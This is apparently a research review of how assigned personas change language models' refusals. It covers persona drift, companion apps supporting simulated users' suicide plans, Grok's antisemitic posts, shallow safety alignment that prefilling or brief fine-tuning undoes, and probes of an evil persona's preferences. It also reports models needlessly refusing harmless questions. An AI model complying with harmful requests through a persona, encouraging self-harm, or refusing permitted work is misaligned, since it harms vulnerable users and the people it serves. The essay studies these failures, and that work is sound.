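To see how refusals changed, the researchers cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points from beginning to end and added a test question as the user's next message. Each question went to a fresh copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another. The questions came from XSTest, a set of 450. Some are harmless but sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python script (a running program), and others are similar questions that a model should refuse.

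At the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more of the unsafe questions than the same models without one. They refused more of these questions as the conversation went on, until they refused about as often as the models without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing someone pain when it was the first message but flatly refused it after 102 rounds.

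The models played the character less faithfully over the same period. A judge model gave the replies lower marks for style, knowledge of the character's life and staying in role, and the models' answers to a personality test became less like the character's and more like the default's. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the default's. Larger models kept more of the character, but even Gemini lost some of it. The models seem to have gone back to being the Assistant rather than become erratic.

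The initial gap in refusals may look worse than it was. The judge counted a refusal only if the reply explicitly declined, so a joke or a digression counted as an answer. When Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, was asked how to snipe a politician, it took "snipe" to mean exposing the man's failings, so its reply would not have helped anyone kill him. The unsafe questions also include one about what kind of drug crack is, which can be looked up in any encyclopedia. The experiment is good evidence that refusals return, but it doesn't show how much dangerous help the personas gave before that.

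### Interviews and tasks

From the start, models with a persona refused more harmless questions than the default did, and in the interviews these refusals increased as the conversation went on. Gemma 3 27B, as the witch Mary Sibley, at first described how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds. In the conversations about tasks, needless refusals didn't increase, and the models more often gave the kind of explanation the default would give.

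A fading persona can't by itself explain why refusals of harmless questions rose, because the default refused fewer of them to begin with. Refusals rose most for questions about public figures or fictional characters. A hundred personal questions in a row may make a model more likely to refuse requests for personal information, but the researchers didn't test that.

The character faded faster in conversations about tasks, even among conversations of equal length. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that, even without an assigned persona, practical requests keep a model close to the Assistant and emotional conversations move it away. A model that returns to safe behaviour after a hundred rounds of recipes and travel plans may therefore not do so when a lonely user talks to it in a companion app.

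The researchers suggest that the persona instruction has less effect as the conversation grows longer. Another possible explanation, based on the odds calculation of Wolf and colleagues, is that a hundred harmless replies are evidence that the speaker is well behaved. Filling the hundred rounds with menacing talk in character could distinguish between these explanations. Refusals should still return if length alone reduces the persona's effect, but they should weaken further if the content of the replies matters.

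A persona weakens refusals most in the first message, so someone who wants a harmful answer gains little from waiting and can easily start a new conversation. The persona's fading is a problem for developers who want a character to last. The researchers propose giving the model the persona's description and only the parts of the conversation relevant to the latest message. If that worked, it might also prolong the period of weaker refusals.

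### Companion apps and simulated users

Replika gives users an AI friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk to tens of millions of characters that other users have created. Two studies from 2026 tested both apps by having a language model play a vulnerable user. In these studies, "persona" means the simulated user, but in this report the assigned persona is the app's own character.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) built nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an attachment to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist chose among drafts of their descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the users, partly because it could stay in these roles without refusing. Each user first spent 40 exchanges getting acquainted with the companion, then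 went through nine risky scenarios of about fifteen turns each. GPT-5 labelled every reply by type and by whether it was harmful.

Replika's replies were harmful in 15.2% of 1,674 exchanges, and Character.AI's in 35.7% of 1,586. Very few of these replies were hostile. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, which is harmless when someone is talking about a hobby. But when a simulated user said they intended to do something dangerous, 72% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful, as were 60% of Character.AI's. In one case, Replika praised a self-destructive plan as a sign of determination and promised to help the user stick to it.

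Replika changed the subject or set a limit in only 79 replies, one of which was harmful. Of the 23 replies that set a limit, 18 went to the incel, mostly when he was aggressive. Replika was apparently more likely to resist open hostility than a quiet plan for self-harm.

The overall rates are uncertain. The judge agreed with a human label on 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, but about 85% of all Replika's replies were labelled harmless. If the sample had a similar mix, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed nearly as often. The overall rate of 15.2% also includes the friendly exchanges at the beginning, so the rate in the risky scenarios was higher. The contrast between supportive replies to dangerous plans and replies that set a limit is large enough to remain even if the judge made many errors.

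Character.AI's higher rate wasn't caused by testing nasty characters. Juneja and Lomidze used a neutral boyfriend and a neutral girlfriend, and avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which they thought would inflate the figures.

### A bully, a friend and a therapist

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots, including one playing a bully, respond to simulated users in a suicidal crisis. The team, mostly from Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user was having suicidal thoughts in half of them and had begun to plan suicide in the other half. The six simulated users ranged from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. On Character.AI, they talked to a bully, a best friend or a therapist, all running on the same underlying model. They also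 talked to Replika and to four general chatbots in their default mode.

A judge model, GPT-5.4, checked replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and could flag several in one reply. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five flags and the average number of two particular flags per conversation.

| System | Conversations with five or more flags | Shaming the user (suicidal thoughts) | Helping a harmful plan along (planning) |
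|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 4.60 | 0.95 |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% | 0.02 | 2.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The three Character.AI characters are too close in the first column to rank, since each figure comes from 120 conversations, but the kind of harm differed between them. The bully shamed users who were having suicidal thoughts, while the friend almost never did. Once a user had begun to plan, the friend drew more than twice as many flags per conversation as the bully for helping the plan along. It also drew slightly more flags overall (21.2 against 19.7). Wang and colleagues had suggested agreeable personalities as an easy way to make models less toxic,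 but a friendly companion may well be less toxic and still be more dangerous to someone in a crisis.

A character's label also does not reliably predict its behaviour. In one conversation, a therapist character mocked a man for his drinking and told him that his wife was disappointed in him.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they didn't check the judge's verdicts on the conversations. They disagreed most about "substituting professional care", which only four of the six accepted as defined. That behaviour accounts for about a third of Grok's flags at the planning stage, and displacing human contact accounts for another third. Grok therefore resembles the companion apps in the number of flags, but less clearly in their severity. A simpler measure is consistent with the judge's totals for the companion apps. When the user had begun to plan, these apps offered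 crisis resources or a referral in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general chatbots.

### Is the character to blame, or the product?

Three very different characters on the same Character.AI model produced similar amounts of harmful output, so the amount doesn't seem to depend on how unpleasant the character is. Nobody tested that model without a character, so it is unclear whether having any character weakens its safeguards, as the persona "a normal person" did for ChatGPT.

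Among the general chatbots, Grok 4.3 reached the companion apps' level with no assigned character, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed far below it. A high rate therefore does not require a companion character, and differences between the underlying systems matter a great deal. One such difference could be training on characters' dialogue, which weakened refusals in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Liao and colleagues say they can't determine from their data whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. But elsewhere in the paper they call the harm structural and link it to apps designed to keep users engaged, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The missing experiment would give Claude or GPT the best friend's description, run the Character.AI model with no description, and repeat the conversations. The character would be the cause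 if Claude's failure rate rose sharply, while the companies' training and safeguards would explain most of the gap if it barely changed.

Even then, the results would apply only to simulated users in artificial crises. Both teams tested the products at one point in time, and companies that make AI companions update their models without announcing it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, a few lines of instructions appear to have changed the character of Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. On July 8, it praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Jewish Insider, it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into someone's house.

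Musk announced on July 4 that Grok was much improved. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt that weekend. The new version instructed the chatbot to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) adds that the claims had to be substantiated.

xAI blamed something else. In a statement on the night of July 11, whose technical explanation the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 the next afternoon. The set had eleven instructions, some of them as innocent as replying in the language of the post.

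xAI says it ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as telling it like it is and being unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, according to the company, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

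The lines describe a blunt, sociable person who talks like the people around him, and none of them told Grok to be a Nazi. According to xAI, the extremism came from those people. If so, the failure resembles that of the companion apps, where the character also agreed with the user when it should have objected. It also fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, since it is hard for a model to match the tone of a hateful thread while refusing to be hateful. Under the persona selection model, the explanation would instead be that a speaker who boasts of offending the politically correct is more likely to be a bigot, whatever the thread contains.

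### What xAI's account leaves unproved

In its statement, xAI gave no results from the ablations. It didn't report how many posts it reran, how often Grok's answers were hateful with each line in place, or whether the three lines were enough on their own. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether xAI tested its explanation thoroughly or made a plausible guess.

The mirroring explanation also does not easily explain abusive posts that Grok made when there was no extremist content to mirror. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.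 Musk had suggested the same explanation when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". If Grok began the abuse in threads with no extremist posts, the line about offending people, or something in the model itself, must have played a larger part.

xAI's statement doesn't discuss the "politically incorrect" line that it had added on purpose a few days earlier. The company removed that permission from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but a similar one appeared in the prompt of Grok 4, the model that replaced it, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out. Such lines do have some effect. The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok under successive prompts, and its answers moved to the right on more than half of them by July 11, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On abortion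 and discrimination they still leaned left. A shift of that kind is a long way from praising Hitler, so the test neither convicts the published prompt nor clears it.

xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is the hardest to accept. The instructions may well have set off the behaviour, since xAI says that no other service using its models was affected. But a model can fail to follow an instruction, as many do when an assigned persona calls for something harmful. xAI published no comparison showing whether another company's model, or an earlier Grok, would have written the same posts when given the same eleven lines and the same threads.

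xAI says it tests Grok's prompt against "the distribution of personas on X", presumably meaning the kinds of people who post there, but it doesn't say whether the July 7 update went through those tests. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), Rosen, Lankford and other senators and representatives asked whether evaluations before the May and July releases had shown any signs of antisemitism. In August, xAI again blamed an "unintended update" in a letter to other members of Congress. It was the company's second such explanation in two months. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, the company blamed a rogue employee, as Gold recalls in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

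Deleting the instructions didn't fully remove the character. A few days later, xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI explained that the model searched because it had no surname (quoted in Willison, 2025), and changed the prompt again.

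## Do the results show that refusal values are shallow?

A few lines in a system prompt seem to have changed how Grok behaved in public, and persona descriptions of about fifty words made open models help with harmful requests. Whether these results show that post-training gives models only shallow values depends on what "shallow" means. A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others, which researchers can look for in a model's choices whether or not the model feels anything.

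### Three meanings of "deep"

A value may be deep in the sense that prompts can't easily dislodge it. The harmful response rate under attack measures this fairly directly.

A refusal value may also be deep in the sense that all of the model's personas share it. A model with such a value would refuse to help with a poisoning whether it was speaking as a nurse, a pirate or a dictator.

Finally, a value may be deep because it guides more of a model's behaviour than the wording of its refusals. A model with such a value would favour harmless tasks when given a choice, suggest safe alternatives and point out dangers that nobody had mentioned.

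A model can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer trains a model to apologise whenever a message mentions explosives. It might keep doing so under every prompt and persona, but also refuse to help mining engineers and agree to help poisoners. Another model might protect users in many ways that don't involve refusal, then stop when its system prompt tells it to be a dictator.

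Persona experiments mostly test the first two kinds of depth. When ChatGPT became abusive as "a terrible person", a single instruction had removed its restraint, and the new persona didn't share that restraint. The result doesn't show whether the Assistant's restraint had ever consisted of more than apologizing.

### A thin layer over an indifferent model

The most pessimistic reading is that post-training teaches a model to produce refusals and changes little else, so once a persona gets past the refusals, nothing deeper prevents harmful output. Deshpande and colleagues leaned toward this view in 2023, when they thought their results pointed to the "brittleness" of training on human feedback, which relies on people to find failures and apply "toxicity patches". But they saw only ChatGPT's replies, so they couldn't tell whether the persona had bypassed a superficial patch or suppressed a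 deeper value.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provided more direct evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat models with their base models, using 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then started the replies of its base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, which made the base model look almost as safe as the chat model. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

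The team also measured where in a reply post-training had changed the model's predictions. They compared the chat model's and the base model's predictions for each token (a word or part of a word) in harmful answers. The predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat model therefore tended to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, and its harmful response rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the answer. Further training also undid the refusals quickly, with six updates on 100 harmful examples raising Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

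Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. By their definition, a deeply aligned model can recover after a harmful start. Ordinary training rarely teaches recovery, because people don't usually write examples that begin with harmful advice and end with a refusal. A model that nearly always opens with an apology also produces few harmful starts for training to penalise.

This could explain why personas work. A dictator wouldn't open with "I apologize, but I cannot", so an instruction to imitate him makes the usual opening unlikely. But it less easily explains why, in Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B stayed safe as an agreeable person but not as a careless one. If any change of voice were enough, both personas should have made the model unsafe. The explanation holds only if agreeable people are much more likely than careless people to open with an apology.

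Another interpretation of the base-model result is that the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" may work by selecting a character. It indicates what kind of speaker the model is continuing, and someone who has just declined a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Marks and colleagues think post-training also works by selecting a character.

### What has followed since 2024

Later research suggests that this shallowness depends on how developers train a model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training concentrates on the opening of a reply because a base model can already predict the rest of a refusal, and that models should learn to abandon harmful text at any point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly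 as a standard method, averaged over three models. That improves on what Qi and colleagues measured, but the change may still be shallow, because making unsafe words less likely throughout a reply doesn't show that the model favours safe outcomes.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), the pessimistic reading is that safety training makes harmful output less likely but doesn't remove the ability to produce it. This is probably true, but it isn't evidence that the model is indifferent to harm. A pharmacist knows which drugs would kill a customer, and that knowledge doesn't show that the pharmacist is indifferent to killing people. The remaining ability matters for security because an attacker may find a way to bring it out.

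The philosopher Raphaël Millière makes a stronger case in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025). He compares attacks on models with the tricks fraudsters play on office workers. For example, a caller might claim to be a colleague with an urgent deadline, so that the employee's duty to help conflicts with the duty to protect confidential files. A careful employee can stop and ask what might go wrong, or whether there is a safer way to help. Millière argues that post-training doesn't give models this ability. It strengthens tendencies to respond to certain kinds of prompt in certain ways, and when two tendencies conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one the model follows.

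This argument is mainly about the third kind of depth. Millière takes real deliberation to mean noticing when norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations, judging how much each norm matters, resolving the conflict on principle and acting on the result. A persona creates such a conflict, between staying in character and avoiding harm.

Millière's main evidence about reasoning models comes from DeepSeek-R1, which sometimes raised a safety concern in its written reasoning and then produced the harmful content anyway. These are selected examples from one model released in early 2025, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Millière acknowledges that OpenAI's o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4, and that people also give in under pressure, so a lapse can't by itself prove that a model lacks values. He defines alignment by behaviour partly to avoid saying what a model would need to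 have moral values.

Another result is harder to reconcile with plain indifference. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into replies that were already harmful, and many models then stopped and refused. A simple classifier could also detect whether the text was harmful from the activations at the marker. The classifier shows only that the activations contain this information, but the refusals suggest that the models can act on it.

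The marker before a reply can't alone determine whether a model refuses, because a persona's replies follow the same marker and models often comply with harmful requests in them. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the start of a reply but became easier to distinguish as it went on. A model may therefore be better at recognising harm in a half-written answer than in a request. This is consistent with a model that responds to harm but doesn't always detect it in time. It is also consistent with refusal being a habit tied to one position in the conversation, since developers train models to refuse immediately after the marker.

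### Values that belong to the Assistant

Marks and colleagues attribute values to characters, arguing that it makes sense to discuss the beliefs and goals of people in a story even if it is questionable to attribute goals to the program that writes it. On this reading, post-training can give the Assistant strong values, and a persona replaces the Assistant with a character who doesn't hold them. The persona's cruelty is then not evidence about the Assistant's values, just as one character's cruelty in a novel is not evidence about another character's kindness.

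Models can learn facts about a character and act on them when they play it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's responses in German, but the model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Models may be able to learn a character's reluctance to cause harm in the same way.

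On both this reading and the pessimistic one, the model may have no underlying concern for harm that all its characters share. The two readings differ on whether the Assistant has values of its own or has only learned to refuse. If post-training teaches only refusals, the Assistant should be indifferent to harm whenever a refusal isn't called for. If the values are its own, they should also influence its other choices.

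This reading could excuse any harmful reply, since a defender can always attribute it to a different character, so it is testable only if it leads to predictions that could fail. A kind persona should refuse harmful requests, a cruel one should favour harm and not merely tolerate it, and the Assistant's values should be intact when the Assistant returns. The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Llama's agreeable persona was as safe as its baseline, but on the Qwen models every persona was more dangerous than the baseline. The third prediction has some support, since the refusal rate in long conversations returned to about its default as the persona faded.

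Even if this reading is correct, it offers little reassurance about safety. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona, and if a model helps commit fraud under another persona, the fraud still harms the victim even though the Assistant would have refused.

### What happens to preferences under an evil persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested whether an evil persona favours harm or merely stops avoiding it. They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used the model's choices to score each task, with higher scores for tasks it tended to pick.

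They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts a task's score from the model's activations, using only the default Assistant's choices. The probe defines a direction in the activations that represents preference. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores calculated from the model's choices at about 0.87 for Gemma and about 0.94 for a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

The main test paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics and gave Gemma replies that had already carried them out. Without a persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average. The units have no everyday meaning, but the direction of the difference is meaningful. Since the replies carried out the tasks, the probe can't have been detecting the words of a refusal.

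When the researchers then assigned Gemma the persona of a man who enjoys other people's suffering, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher than the harmless ones. If post-training had taught Gemma only to refuse, bypassing the refusal should have left a difference near zero. The reversal fits better with the persona's preferences replacing the Assistant's, although the new preference was only about a quarter as strong as the old one.

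To check whether the text alone could explain the reversal, the team trained a similar probe on a separate model that only converts text into numbers. This probe scored harmful tasks 3.23 points lower without a persona and 1.01 points lower with the evil persona, so the difference shrank but didn't reverse. Gemma's own difference also shrank but didn't reverse under Aura, a harmless persona that claims to have inner experiences, so assigning just any persona wasn't enough to cause the reversal.

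The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only after a completed reply. In Qwen, or when measured at the end of the user's message, the difference moved towards zero but didn't cross it. That weaker result fits indifference about as well as a partial change of character.

The probe also worked to some extent for other personas. The evil persona's choices correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). But when the team applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activations under the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated positively with that persona's choices (0.24). This correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one. The direction seems to represent, at least partly, what the current character prefers.

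Steering experiments support this. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose a given task about 99% of the time when they steered towards it and about 1% when they steered away from it. Steering could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't just measure obedience to the persona prompt. But Qwen barely responded to steering, and removing the direction from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma doesn't depend on the direction to choose.

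In one test, Gemma refused every harmful request without steering, even with the evil persona. In a printed example, it described itself as a harmless AI assistant and declined to adopt the persona. When steered moderately along the preference direction, it complied with 95% of the harmful requests as the evil persona and 45% as the Assistant.

This complicates the case for replacement. An evil preference in the activations didn't always produce evil behaviour, so refusal may be a partly separate barrier, which would fit the pessimistic reading. But the printed refusal was in the Assistant's voice, so the persona may not have taken over in those conversations. In the test where preferences reversed, the researchers had supplied the compliant reply, which could have pushed Gemma further into the role.

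Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, but found no clear one. They trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the Assistant, and used each probe to predict the other personas' choices. If the Assistant's preferences underlay those of every persona, the prediction errors should have leaned towards the Assistant more than towards any other persona. Instead, they leaned slightly more towards a mathematician persona, and about as much towards two others as towards the Assistant.

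That is evidence against the second kind of depth, in which every persona shares the value. It also weakens the idea that the Assistant keeps its own preferences while playing a villain. But linear probes in one model could miss such preferences, and a hidden agent with unfamiliar goals might not resemble any of the seven personas.

### Prompted villains and badly trained models

A persona that only temporarily replaces the Assistant should differ from training that changes the model's values. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and found that the Assistant's probe could no longer predict the model's choices (the correlation was −0.10), nor could the sadist's probe predict the Assistant's (0.05). Between prompted personas in Gemma, the correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.7. This suggests that training changed more than a prompt would, but the comparison is between two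 different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe did predict the choices of characters that other researchers had trained into the model.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared prompted villains with badly trained models more directly. The study used a psychological questionnaire with 30 scored items on five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B answered it as eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist, a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. Copies of the same models trained on insecure code answered it without a persona.

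The toxic personas gave low ratings for care and fairness, even when their ratings for loyalty, authority or purity were very high. The badly trained copies still rated care and fairness highly, and their ratings for the other areas rose. None of the eight personas reproduced the moral profile of the badly trained copies.

Costa and Vicente suggest that bad training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and perhaps also makes the Assistant more villainous. They had the models answer as 100 ordinary personas. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent, though most of that loss occurred with secure code too.

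The prompted villains had a recognisable moral outlook, as one would expect if another character had replaced the Assistant. But the Assistant would give the same answers if it were only playing a villain, so the questionnaire can't show which happened. The copies given harmful training are a problem for the simplest version of Marks and colleagues' account, in which such training just turns the Assistant into a villain the model had already learned. Costa and Vicente also cite Mingxuan Li and colleagues, who found that prompting a model to be evil and training it on harmful data led to different patterns of harmful replies.

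A questionnaire shows only which statements a model endorses. The badly trained GPT-4.1 rated care highly, yet its score on a general test of alignment fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. High ratings in every area might also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. The eight personas also cannot represent every possible villain. For example, none was sarcastic, although several of the features OpenAI linked to this kind of training in GPT-4o involved sarcasm.

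### Lines in a play

The most favourable reading is that the model is performing. If a user asks for a villain's opinion and the model gives one, that is no more evidence of the model's values than playing Iago is of an actor's morals. This reading has some support. GPT-4o stayed in character as Spiral but kept refusing, and the comforting feature stayed active under all of Danilov and colleagues' personas. Models' weak portrayals of villains could also mean that the Assistant's values still influence the performance.

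This is a reasonable defence of much of the toxic speech in the experiments. When one fictional character threatens or insults another, nobody is in danger and the author hasn't insulted anyone.

Instructions still work when they appear in fiction, so if a character explains a fraud in enough detail to carry it out, a reader can use the plan. An actor whose script calls for a poisoning only pretends to poison the glass, and being in character wouldn't excuse him if he used real poison.

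A performer that kept the Assistant's values would write the threat but leave out details that would work in real life. A model that includes them has either temporarily lost those values or failed to notice that the details would work outside the story. The second explanation partly preserves the performance reading, because a performer could make that mistake and still hold the Assistant's values. But it can't explain cases in which the model recognises the danger and helps anyway, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes seems to have done in Millière's examples.

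Many of the harmful response rates also count replies that would be useless to a criminal, so they don't measure how often a model does more than play its assigned persona.

Toxic speech can also have effects outside the fiction. The bully on Character.AI shamed simulated users with suicidal thoughts, and a real user in that state would feel the insult even from a fictional character. Grok's posts about Hitler were visible to people who had never asked for a performance. The performance interpretation holds only if everyone affected has reason to treat the words as fiction.

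### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment distinguishes between the three readings, but one could. Researchers would write two character descriptions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the character is cruel, and include the same instructions to stay in character in both. They would then give each character two kinds of request, one for something harmful only within the story, such as a threat, and one for harmful instructions that would work in reality. They would remove names and the character's style from the instructions, so that judges assessed only whether the content would help someone do harm.

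The experiment would also need a choice that gives the model nothing to refuse. For example, the model could choose between two accurate painkiller leaflets for a real patient, one of which makes the maximum dose easier to find. The researchers would repeat this with many similar choices. The readings predict different results.

| Test | Thin layer of refusals | Values belong to the Assistant | Performance |
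|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant chooses a leaflet | No steady preference | Safer leaflet | Safer leaflet |
| Kind character is asked for working instructions | Often gives them | Refuses | Refuses |
| Cruel character is asked for a threat | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |
| Cruel character is asked for working instructions | Often gives them | Often gives them | Leaves out the details that work |
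| Cruel character chooses a leaflet | No steady preference | More dangerous leaflet | Safer leaflet |

The leaflet choices matter most because they show which option a model chooses when it can't refuse. Threats alone wouldn't help distinguish between the readings, since every reading predicts them. Researchers with access to the activations could also repeat Gilg and colleagues' measurement while the model makes choices as the cruel character. A reversed preference together with a dangerous choice would be much stronger evidence of replacement than either result alone.

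The answer could differ between models. GPT-4o as Spiral behaved like a performer, and Llama's personas behaved more like different people, while refusal values in the Qwen models look more like a thin layer. Researchers can run the full experiment on open models such as Llama and Qwen, but only the developers of Claude and GPT-6 can measure those models' activations.
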